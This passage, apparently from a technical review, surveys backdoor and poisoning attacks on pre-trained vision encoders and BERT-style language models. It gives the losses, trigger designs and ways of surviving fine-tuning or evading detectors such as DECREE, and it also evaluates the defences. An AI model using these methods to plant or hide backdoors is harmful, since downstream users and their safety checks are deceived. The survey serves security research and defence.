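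Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of planting subtle triggers to the way self-supervised encoders learn. Matching altered views of an image trains an encoder to ignore cropping, recolouring and blurring, and it then tends to ignore a trigger that resembles one of these alterations. They also prove that no backdoor is possible if the trigger is one of the training alterations and the encoder ignores those alterations perfectly, because a clean image and its triggered version then have the same embedding and no classifier built on the encoder can treat them differently. Real encoders don't ignore the alterations perfectly, and an attacker who controls the weights can try to undo what the encoder has learned. The theorem therefore explains why subtle triggers are difficult to plant but doesn't rule them out.

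Warping did succeed as a trigger on many of the CLIP models that Huang and colleagues trained on poisoned data. Such triggers may work better with CLIP because its standard training only crops the images.

Zhang and colleagues propose INACTIVE, an attack that trains a small network to add the trigger to images. The network's loss rewards changes in hue, saturation and brightness that differ from the alterations used to train the encoder, and penalises visible differences from the original picture. As in BadEncoder, the loss also rewards similarity between the encoder's outputs for triggered images and for the reference images. The attacker alternates between training this network and training the encoder, so each adjusts to the other.

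INACTIVE's average success rate was 99.1%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images. On Google's ImageNet encoder, it succeeded 98.7% of the time. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means two pictures are identical, CIFAR-10 images with INACTIVE's trigger scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for images with BadEncoder's white square.

An attacker has fewer ways to use the less visible trigger. They can put a white sticker on a real road sign, but they normally need access to the image file to make a faint change across the whole picture.

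### Triggers that already resemble the target

A user might retrain a downloaded CLIP on clean image-caption pairs to try to erase any backdoor. This works fairly well against a simple patch, because nothing in the clean data reinforces the link that the attacker trained between the patch and the target class. BadCLIP, a 2024 attack by Liang and colleagues, withstands this retraining by choosing a trigger that the clean model already associates with the target class.

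The researchers chose "banana" as the target. They first held CLIP's weights fixed and adjusted the colours of a 16 × 16 pixel patch until images with the patch had embeddings close to those of banana captions and real banana photographs. They then trained the model on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Because the patched images were already close to the target, the weights needed to change less than they would for an arbitrary patch. Later training on clean banana images also tends to preserve the features the backdoor depends on.

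The BadCLIP attack succeeded 98.8% of the time before any defence and 89.6% after CleanCLIP, which retrains the model on clean image-caption pairs. The same defence cut the success rate of an ordinary patch trigger from 96% to 17%. After CleanCLIP, a trigger matched to both captions and photographs succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 74% for one matched only to captions and 65% for one matched only to photographs. Choosing the poisoned images more carefully raised the rate from 88% to 89.6%.

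BadCLIP also worked against a linear probe on ImageNet, succeeding 99% of the time. In the later BadCLIP++ experiments, the same attack succeeded 76% of the time, so the success rate evidently depends on details of the setup.

A trigger designed this way works partly as an adversarial example. If the patch already makes a clean CLIP model classify images as bananas, some of the attack's success doesn't come from the altered weights, and retraining could never remove that part. The main comparison in the BadCLIP paper doesn't report the patch's success rate on a clean model, so it doesn't show how large that part is.

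*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar two-step attack, TransTroj. The attacker averages the clean encoder's embeddings of ten reference images and uses the result as a fixed target. The first step is to find a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 10 out of 255 and brings images' embeddings in the clean encoder close to this target. The second step is to train the encoder to bring those embeddings closer still, with an additional loss that keeps the embeddings of clean images in place. The fixed target can't drift during training as BadEncoder's can, so the attack needs no equivalent of L₁.

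Wang and colleagues let the user fine-tune the whole model, which is a harder test for a backdoor than keeping the encoder frozen. With a ViT-B/16 transformer, TransTroj succeeded more than 99% of the time on all six downstream tasks, while BadEncoder stayed below 1%. The gap was smaller on two older types of network, where BadEncoder succeeded 75% and 81% of the time on the pet-breed task.

The attacker doesn't need to know which dataset the user will choose, as long as it includes the target class. With "sunflower" as the target, a single altered ResNet-18 passed the backdoor on to classifiers for three image collections, with attack success rates between 98.7% and 100%.

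### Detection and segmentation

Encoders are also used in object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, and in segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a backdoor that would carry over to both. They wanted the detector to report a banana wherever the trigger appeared in a picture.

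Existing backdoors rarely did this. They taught the model to associate a whole picture containing the trigger with the target class, but an object detector classifies each part of the picture separately, so the backdoor works only if the detector classifies the trigger itself as the target object.

Liu and colleagues made two changes. First, they gave the trigger the colours and texture of real bananas, reasoning that different vision tasks share such low-level features. Second, they placed it alone on a white background in the poisoned training images, at random sizes and positions, so the model had nothing else to associate with bananas. When they pasted the same trigger onto ordinary photographs instead, the success rate on ImageNet detection fell from 88% to 20%.

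In models pre-trained with labels, where the attacker can label the trigger images "banana", the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time in detection and 99.6% in segmentation on COCO, a standard benchmark for both tasks. None of the seven older attacks exceeded 7% in either task. But on Google's self-supervised SimCLR encoder, where the attacker has to match embeddings as BadEncoder does, the attack succeeded only 37.6% of the time in detection. BadEncoder succeeded only 0.4% of the time in detection, although it still worked on 74% of images in ordinary classification.

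A banana-textured patch might fool a detector even without a backdoor. Liu and colleagues partly tested this on ViTAEv2-B, a large transformer. The clean model already classified every image with the patch as a banana, but a detector built on it reported a banana in only 0.7% of cases. After the attack, the detector did so in 52.9% of cases. The altered weights therefore caused nearly all of the effect in detection, but not in classification.

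In all these experiments, the user trained only the detector or segmentation layers and left the encoder frozen.

### Language models and multimodal assistants

A provider can alter a pre-trained language model in much the same way. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) attacked models such as BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in sentences. The attacker inserts a trigger, a rare string such as "cf" or "mn", into some training sentences and replaces the correct answer for the hidden word with a random word. The attacker then trains the model further on a mixture of clean and altered sentences, so that it learns to produce a misleading representation whenever the trigger appears. Models that users later build on it for other tasks are likely to make mistakes on text containing the trigger.

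Here the attacker aims only for a wrong answer and doesn't choose which one, so they need no reference examples and no knowledge of the user's task. Chen and colleagues tested ten types of task and report that the trigger cut performance by up to 100%. They also found that random replacement words worked better than antonyms.

One defence removes each word of a sentence in turn and checks whether the rest reads more naturally, since a trigger word such as "cf" makes a sentence look odd. Chen and colleagues evade this defence by inserting several triggers, so that removing any one of them leaves the sentence almost as odd as before.

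NeuBA, another attack on pre-trained models, falls between the two approaches. The attacker chooses a fixed list of numbers for the model to output for each trigger, and the user's classifier then assigns some label to that list. In a task with two classes, a few lists can be enough to produce both labels. With more classes, the attacker may not have a list that produces the intended label. When Wang and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10 images, the classifier didn't label any of the lists as "dog".

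Developers often build multimodal assistants, which are chatbots that also accept images, by connecting a pre-trained vision encoder, such as CLIP's, to a language model through a small additional network. If they keep the encoder frozen, any backdoor in it enters the assistant unchanged. The encoder could then give a stop sign with the trigger an embedding that resembles a truck's, and the language model would have no other information about the image with which to correct the error.

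Whether the backdoor works in an assistant depends on which embeddings the assistant uses. BadEncoder controls the single embedding of the whole image, whereas many assistants take a separate embedding for each patch. The backdoor may not carry over to these assistants, since one that worked on most images in classification almost never worked in a detector built on the same encoder. An attacker targeting assistants could instead apply the same three losses to the patch embeddings.

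## Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

Whether a backdoor survives depends mostly on which weights the user changes. If the user freezes the encoder and trains only a classifier, every triggered image keeps the embedding the attacker gave it, however long the training lasts. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder and erases many backdoors. Some newer attacks survive it, and a few produce backdoors that stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the model.

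### Why full fine-tuning can erase a backdoor

The user's clean images don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. The backdoor fades as a side effect, because the weights that give a triggered stop sign the embedding of a priority sign also help process ordinary images, and each training step adjusts them for the user's task.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor quickly. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, tested BadEncoder on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with STL-10 as the user's task. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the encoder frozen. After one pass through the data with every layer trainable, which took about 14 seconds of processor time, the rate was 12.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Sha and colleagues concluded that backdoors in encoders cannot survive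 fine-tuning of the whole model. The later TransTroj experiments showed that this conclusion was too strong, because TransTroj survived such fine-tuning, and so did BadEncoder on two older types of network.

Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on the fine-tuning data and on where the backdoor is in the network. *Context is the Key* (2024) reports that backdoors in vision transformers weakened more when the user had more fine-tuning data, even if it differed from the attacker's data. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes attacks on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. When the attacker planted the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, it succeeded only 10.8% of the time afterwards, while backdoors in more stable parts persisted.

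### Latent Backdoor and NeuBA

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced Latent Backdoor in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The attack relies on the user freezing the early layers. In their main example, the attacker publishes a face-recognition model and wants fine-tuned versions of it to misidentify anyone wearing the trigger as a particular person. The published model doesn't need to have a class for that person yet.

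The attacker temporarily adds the person as a class and designs a trigger that produces similar features at a chosen layer, K. Further training then strengthens the resemblance, using the loss

$$J = \ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_K(x \oplus e),\, \phi\big)$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss for image x with label y, F_K is the output of layer K, e is the trigger, φ represents the target person's features at that layer, and D is the distance between the layer's output and those features. Finally, the attacker puts the original output layer back, which removes the person from the list of classes.

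If a user adds the person to their own system and keeps the first K layers frozen, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for a stranger with the trigger as for the real person. If those layers learn to recognise the person, the system will usually accept the stranger too. The attacker can encourage users to freeze these layers by recommending it in the model's instructions.

The attack succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time on four tasks. In the face-recognition test, the backdoor was in the 14th of 16 layers, and success fell from 100% to zero if the user trained any earlier layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports this fall as 99% to 0%. Training more layers also made the user's model less accurate, because the user had too few photographs. Someone with a small dataset therefore has a good reason to follow the attacker's advice.

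NeuBA, which links each trigger to a fixed output, doesn't require frozen layers. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used six small chessboard triggers and expected fine-tuning to preserve the links if the triggers were rare enough. After full fine-tuning of a VGG network and a vision transformer, the attack had a 100% success rate on three image tasks with two classes each. But they took the best result for each class across several training runs, because the class a trigger produced could change from run to run.

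The result didn't carry over to a harder task. When Jin and colleagues tried NeuBA on a ResNet-50 that sorted aerial photographs into 45 classes, the fine-tuned model misclassified 7.46% of triggered images and about 7.4% of clean ones, so the trigger had essentially no effect. The number of classes may explain the difference, but so may the type of network. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, and Zhang and colleagues had already found NeuBA less dependable in a VGG network with this feature.

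### Hiding a backdoor until the user trains the model

Latent Backdoor is hard to notice before fine-tuning because the target class is missing from the model's outputs. But Shin and Park (2024) point out in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* that the trigger still changes the model's internal features. Their attack, DeferBad, also suppresses the backdoor's effect on the model's outputs. They first plant an ordinary backdoor, then retrain some of the layers on triggered images with correct labels.

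In a network without batch normalisation, Shin and Park retrain only the last few layers. The early layers still respond to the trigger, but the last layers learn to cancel that response. The user's fine-tuning can easily undo the cancellation, because it changes the last layers and includes no triggered images to maintain it. They tested this on small classifiers, not on foundation models.

Poison-then-Hide, the attack by Jin and colleagues, applies a similar idea to larger encoders and has three stages.

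To choose the trigger, the attacker collects images from the kind of task the user is likely to have and fine-tunes several practice models on them. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that makes these models choose the target class but has little effect on the original model. In the experiments, the pattern could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

To poison the encoder, the attacker trains the original encoder on the same kind of images, adding the trigger and the target label to 5% of them. The model learns the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and two other loss terms keep it close to the original.

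**Hiding the backdoor.** The attacker trains the model again to stop choosing the target class for triggered images. The penalty for each image is

$$\Phi = \max\big(0,\; 2 + z_{\text{target}} - \max_{k \neq \text{target}} z_k\big)$$

where z_k is the model's score for class k. If the target scores 5 and the best other class scores 3, the penalty is 4. It reaches zero once another class leads the target by at least 2. The attacker then releases the model.

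The second stage seems to account for much of the backdoor's survival. Jin and colleagues compared versions of the model with about equally strong backdoors, and those that had learned the ordinary task better tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning. They suggest, but don't prove, that the backdoor comes to depend on features the user's task also needs, so fine-tuning preserves them. Hiding the backdoor evidently isn't what makes it survive, since in one test, removing the suppression term from the third stage only lowered the attack's success rate after fine-tuning from 59% to 52%.

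### How well Poison-then-Hide works

The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after full fine-tuning. The attacker and the user had different images from the same dataset.

| Encoder | User's task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial photographs | 0.01 | 87.1 |
| CLIP | Aerial photographs | 6.1 | 60.4 |
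| ResNet-50 | Tissue samples | 57.6 | 97.8 |
| CLIP | Tissue samples | 12.9 | 73.3 |

The low attack success rates before fine-tuning are weaker evidence of a dormant backdoor than they seem. On aerial photographs, the hidden models had a clean accuracy of about 2%, roughly what guessing among 45 classes would give. A model that can't yet recognise a parking lot is unlikely to mistake other images for one. Training a linear probe on the frozen, hidden encoder would better test whether the backdoor is dormant.

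The trigger might work partly as an adversarial example, because the attacker designs it to fool practice models that have no backdoor. Testing it on a clean encoder fine-tuned in the same way would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Another experiment suggests that the trigger does little on its own. When the user's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to zero.

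### Results under domain shift, and a misleading success rate

Jin and colleagues then made the user's images differ from the attacker's. In one test, they used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and evaluated the fine-tuned models on images from a hospital absent from the user's training data. The target class was "no tumour", so a successful attack would make the model miss a tumour.

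With only two classes, and roughly half the images really showing no tumour, a model that ignores the trigger would still score about 50% on the ordinary success rate. Jin and colleagues therefore report a stricter rate as well:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{\text{tumour images that the trigger changes from "tumour" to "no tumour"}}{\text{all tumour images}}$$

The strict rate leaves out images of the target class. It also does not count a missed tumour as a success for the attack if the model would have missed it without the trigger.

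| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary rate | ResNet-50, strict rate | DINOv2, ordinary rate | DINOv2, strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.9 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 40.5 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88.3 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 13.9 |
| FAB | 87.8 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 23.2 |
| Latent Backdoor | 57.0 | 1.9 | 33.9 | 2.5 |

(Hibernated Backdoor trains a model so that learning from clean images also moves it towards the backdoor. FAB, first developed for language models, simulates the user's fine-tuning while planting the backdoor.)

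With ResNet-50, Latent Backdoor appears to work on 57% of images but changes the answer for only 1.9% of tumours. Poison-then-Hide still leads on the strict measure, by a fairly small margin over Hibernated Backdoor.

The gap between attacks was much wider on aerial photographs. The attacker used the RESISC dataset and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, with "parking lot" as the target in both. Poison-then-Hide had a strict rate of 87.5% with ResNet-50 and 48.9% with CLIP. No other attack exceeded 18% with either encoder.

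For DINOv2, the strict rate was 40.5% on the tissue images and 39.7% on UC Merced, and the ordinary rates were 71.5% and 55.8%. Clean accuracy was 99.3% and 91.3%, so the fine-tuned models would have looked usable. An attacker who can alter a finished DINOv2 can plant a backdoor that survives full fine-tuning, but in these tests the backdoor changed the answer for only about two in five eligible images. The detailed before-and-after results cover ResNet and CLIP but not DINOv2, so they don't show how well the backdoor stays hidden in that model.

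### What the attacker has to guess

The attacker must anticipate the kind of task the user will fine-tune on and a class that it will include. In a test by Jin and colleagues, a change in image style was enough to defeat the attack. The attacker prepared a ResNet-18 for photographs of house numbers, and the strict success rate was 45% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers too. The rate was 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same and clean accuracy was 99.4%.

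A large dataset gives less protection if the attacker has correctly guessed what kind of data the user will fine-tune on. When the attacker had 3,000 images of house numbers and the user had about 200 times as many, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time. This differs from the pattern in *Context is the Key*, probably because the attacker had prepared this backdoor for fine-tuning on similar images.

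Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), claim to need no knowledge of the user's task. They use ImageNet as a stand-in for the user's data. At each step, the attacker simulates a few steps of fine-tuning, which turn the current weights θ into θ′, and then adjusts θ and the trigger e to lower

$$L = \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x+e),\, t\big) + \lambda_u\, \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x),\, y\big) + \lambda_s\, \mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\|\,M_{\theta}(x)\big)$$

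M is the model with the weights shown, t is the target class, and y is the correct label. The first term makes the backdoor work after the simulated fine-tuning, the second keeps the fine-tuned model accurate, and the third makes the released model's answers resemble a clean model's. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the two λs set the terms' relative importance.

The attack was tested on CLIP with five collections of everyday photographs, including pets, flowers and food. In these tests, the user fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The attack's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards, including when the attacker had used only ImageNet.

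Li and colleagues also tried other ways of adapting the model. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time after full fine-tuning, 95.9% when the user trained only the bias terms (constants added inside the network), and 94.1% with prompt tuning, which trains extra inputs and leaves the model's weights alone. These tests seem to come from an easier setting in which the attacker had images from half the classes in the user's dataset, because the LoRA figures exactly match the ones for that setting.

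The claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the task deserves some caution. All five collections show everyday subjects, as ImageNet does, and the user had only 16 labelled images per class, so fine-tuning may not have changed the model much. The target was the first class in each collection, but the paper doesn't explain how the attacker would link that class to one in ImageNet. It also doesn't report how often the trigger works on a clean model after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues didn't include this attack in their comparison, so it is unclear how well it would work on tissue samples or with thousands of training images.

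The evidence on Poison-then-Hide under lighter fine-tuning comes from a single LoRA run on house numbers, which changed 2.5% of the parameters. The attack succeeded 55% of the time, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

### A backdoor that needs a visual prompt

In visual prompt learning, the user freezes the whole model and learns a pattern of pixels to add to every image, often as a border. The pattern steers the model towards the user's task. The user also needs a label mapping from the model's classes to the task's classes. For example, ImageNet's first class might stand for "aeroplane".

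Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, designed a backdoor that needs both this learned prompt and a trigger. The attacker learns a prompt as the user would, trains the model to misclassify prompted images that carry the trigger, and then repeats both steps. When users later learned their own prompts, the attack succeeded about 97% to 99% of the time on everyday objects, house numbers and satellite images. It also worked with prompts of a different shape.

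Without a prompt, the model assigned 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures to the target class, the same as a clean model. A user who compared it with the official version could still notice two changes in accuracy. With ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 72%. Accuracy on the user's CIFAR-10 task rose from 52% to 91% because the attacker had already trained the model on similar images.

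This attack also requires the attacker to guess what kind of data the user will have. With STL-10 as the attacker's data and CIFAR-10 as the user's, it succeeded 98% of the time. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces instead, the rate was 79%, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.5%, too low for anyone to use the model. The attack further requires the user to adopt the provider's label mapping. Yang and colleagues tested image classifiers trained with labels and left CLIP for future work.

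Help Net Security covered this study in a June 2026 news report, *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. According to the report, security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

### What a clean test tells the user

Good accuracy on ordinary images is no evidence against a backdoor at any stage, because every attack here aims to preserve that accuracy. A scan for triggers can reveal more, but it matters when the scan is run. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, all but the last on ResNet-50 models for aerial photographs.

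| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger for each class | Flagged none of five models before fine-tuning and one of five after, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Searches the encoder for a small trigger | Flagged none, before or after |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes parts that clean images rarely activate | 60% success after fine-tuning, compared with 87% without pruning |
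| MIMIC | Trains a cleaner copy of the encoder | Success below 4%, then up to 47% after more fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and retrains the model | 81.5% success after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious images | Rejected 79% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Finds and repairs backdoors in CLIP | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut success to about 2% |

A clean result from Neural Cleanse or DECREE before fine-tuning was therefore no evidence that this backdoor was absent. Scanning after fine-tuning makes more sense, because the backdoor is then active, but a clean result is still weak evidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains this backdoor. If Neural Cleanse flags one in five backdoored models after fine-tuning and no clean ones, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8%. This estimate is rough, because the test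 included only five backdoored models.

A user who knows or suspects a particular trigger can test for it directly by adding it to test images after fine-tuning and counting how many answers change. Repeating the test on a clean encoder fine-tuned on the same data gives a baseline. If few answers change, that is good evidence that the trigger doesn't work on that version of the model, but it isn't good evidence against other triggers.

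A test result also doesn't carry over to later versions of a model. MIMIC's repaired models looked almost clean until Jin and colleagues fine-tuned them again. In the wildlife chain, DeepFaune would need its own test even if DINOv2 passed, and so would the British version that Fergus trained from DeepFaune. A conservation group that retrains the British version on its own photographs would need to test the retrained model too.

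## Can a backdoor be found by inspecting the model?

Someone who has downloaded an encoder has its weights and can run it on any image, but doesn't know the trigger. Most inspection methods therefore try to work out a trigger from the model, a technique called trigger inversion. The inspector adds a random pattern to a set of clean images, then adjusts it step by step until it has the effect a trigger would have. A large enough pattern will work on any model, since pasting a picture of a truck over the whole of each image turns them all into pictures of a truck. So the inspector looks for the smallest pattern that works, and suspects the model if that pattern is unusually small.

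### Why detectors for classifiers don't fit encoders

Neural Cleanse, a widely used form of trigger inversion, works on classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to images, makes the model assign them all to that class. If the pattern for one class is much smaller than the others, Neural Cleanse flags the model and identifies that class as the likely target.

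An encoder has no classes to search through. The inspector could train a classifier on the encoder and scan that instead, but the result depends on guessing the attacker's target. Feng, Tao and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using a backdoored encoder whose target was the digit "one" in photographs of house numbers. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly index, which measures how far the smallest pattern stands out from the rest, exceeds 2. The index was 2.18 for a house-number classifier built on this encoder, but only 1.49 for a traffic-sign classifier and 1.23 for an STL-10 classifier. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in the last two because they have no class for the digit "one".

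### How DECREE works

Feng and colleagues presented their own detector, DECREE, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. It relies on the fact that BadEncoder makes the embeddings of triggered images cluster tightly. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to random images raised the average cosine similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. An inspector can therefore search for a small pattern that makes unrelated images produce nearly the same embedding, without knowing which embedding the attacker chose.

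The pattern consists of colours t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the colours replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An image x becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

and the search solves

$$\min_{m,t}\; \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

where f is the encoder, N is the number of images in a batch, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the image the pattern covers. (The paper prints m and 1 − m the other way round in the first formula, which would make the search favour the largest pattern.)

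DECREE divides the size of the pattern by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, this maximum is 3,072. The search found a pattern of size 473 for one clean encoder, a score of 0.154, and a pattern of size 144 for a backdoored one, a score of 0.047. The planted trigger, a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, has a size of 300, but the search can find a smaller pattern because the encoder also responds to part of the square.

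Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 that they had backdoored with BadEncoder or, for some of the CLIP encoders, with poisoned captions like those of Carlini and Terzis. DECREE flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and two of the clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. All three misses were CLIP encoders with poisoned captions. Different captions about one target have different embeddings, so the triggered images probably cluster less tightly than they do around a single reference image.

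The test conditions were favourable. Feng and colleagues included only strong backdoors, which for BadEncoder meant a success rate of at least 99%. All the encoders were ResNets, so the test covers neither DINOv2 nor the transformer versions of CLIP. The clean CLIP encoders all passed, but Feng and colleagues had trained them further on ImageNet and don't report scanning an official release.

### What defeats DECREE

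DECREE measures how much of the image a pattern covers, so a faint pattern across the whole image counts as large. The colour ripple from the CTRL attack scored about 0.23, in the range of a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues' patch attack scored about the same because its backdoor, which had a success rate below 10% in this test, was too weak to pull the embeddings together. DECREE caught CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch and works more reliably, with a score of about 0.08.

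An attacker can also try to stop triggered images from clustering. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's loss that pushes those images apart. The score rose to 0.14, enough to pass the scan, but the attack's success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker could hardly evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. DRUPE later did both by spreading the triggered images across the target class's region, and Poison-then-Hide also passed the scan.

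### Two newer detectors

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) again searches class by class, using CLIP's text encoder to supply the classes. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scans the text encoder itself for triggers made of words. The table compares both with DECREE.

| | DECREE | CLIP-Inspector | Assimilation Matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part inspected | Image encoder | CLIP used as a classifier | Text encoder |
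| What the inspector needs besides the weights | About 1,000 unlabelled images | About 1,000 unlabelled images, the text encoder and a list of possible target classes | 4,000 text prompts and a related model assumed to be clean |
| Backdoored models flagged | 330 of 333 | 38 of 40 | About 91% for CLIP |
| Clean models flagged | 2 of 111 | 1 of 10 | About 13% for CLIP (calculated) |
| Time per scan | 15–20 seconds on small encoders | Under an hour for 50 classes | About 5 minutes |

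Jindal and colleagues designed **CLIP-Inspector** for cases where a customer pays a provider to adapt CLIP. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text prompts to each image. A dishonest provider can put the backdoor in that network, where a scan of the image encoder would miss it.

For each candidate class c, CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern δ that maximises

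$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq c} s_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where D is the set of unlabelled images and s_k is the similarity between an image and the text for class k. The pattern may cover the whole image but can change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. The search takes only about 32 steps, and a backdoor gives it a shortcut. In one pair of models, the pattern found for the target class worked on 95% of images when the model had a backdoor and on 8% when it didn't.

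CLIP-Inspector flags a model if one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. With 50 classes, chance alone would often produce such a class. A second rule, given only in the supplement, seems to prevent many false alarms by also requiring the pattern to work on at least half the images.

The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because the test included only ten clean models. These contained the CLIP encoders unchanged, and nine passed. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to scanning an official CLIP image encoder, but a pass covers only the 50 or so classes on the inspector's list. The three errors were on images of aircraft, textures and satellite views, where CLIP itself has trouble telling the classes apart.

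Jindal and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector, CLIP-Inspector, by training models to respond only to the exact trigger. The detector still detected eight of the ten models, and the attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 64%.

There is less evidence on detecting backdoors in the image encoder. Jin and colleagues scanned five Poison-then-Hide models, and CLIP-Inspector flagged all three poisoned encoders in a small extra test. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so an inspector would first have to train a classifier on it and again guess the attacker's target.

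**Assimilation Matters** looks for backdoors in text encoders, which split a prompt into tokens and produce an embedding for each. Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger word in a backdoored encoder draws most of the network's attention, and the embeddings of all the tokens become similar. Words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, so the method inserts an artificial embedding near the start of each prompt and adjusts that. It searches for one that makes the token embeddings similar and moves the output away from both its normal value and the output of an "anchor", a related model that the inspector assumes is clean.

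This search also succeeded on OpenAI's official CLIP. Inserting the artificial embedding made the text encoder ignore the rest of the prompt, and an image generator that uses the encoder drew almost the same picture whatever the prompt described. Wang and colleagues call this a "natural backdoor feature" and compare it to adversarial noise that works on many inputs. They don't suggest that anyone planted it. To separate natural features from planted ones, they examine the loss around the embedding they found, which forms a smooth bowl for a planted backdoor and an irregular surface for a natural one.

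The method can't show that the official CLIP model is clean, because it normally uses that model as the anchor. When Wang and colleagues left out the anchor, they detected no backdoors.

The researchers tested 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models but don't state a false-alarm rate. The 13% for CLIP is calculated from their other figures, assuming each test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. For SigLIP, a similar model, the method raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the backdoors. In further tests on CLIP with the same thresholds, only 76% of the flagged models had a backdoor, compared with 87% in the main test, so the true false-alarm rate for CLIP may be higher than 13%.

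Because this scan looks for trigger words, a pass says nothing about image triggers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Each of these detectors depends on a sign that current attacks leave behind, and DRUPE shows that attackers can learn to remove it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could rule out detection altogether. In their setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

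They prove two results, which differ in what the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, the trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier that the inspector can't feasibly detect. The trainer adds a hidden check that treats part of the input as a digital signature, a code that proves who wrote a message, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. This result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

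The second result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. An honest trainer draws each unit's weights g from a standard normal distribution. The dishonest trainer draws them from

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; I + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top}\big)$$

which makes them slightly more spread out along a secret direction ν. This direction involves only a few of the input's numbers. Adding a little of ν to an input then shifts the hidden layer's output enough to change the answer. To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to notice the extra spread without knowing where to look. This is the sparse PCA problem, and no efficient algorithm for it is known when the spread is small enough. The guarantee would fail if someone found one.

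The other kind of model uses random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves. Its guarantee depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, as does some modern encryption. In both cases the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

An undetectable backdoor can still be weak. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides.

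### Does the limit apply to CLIP and DINOv2?

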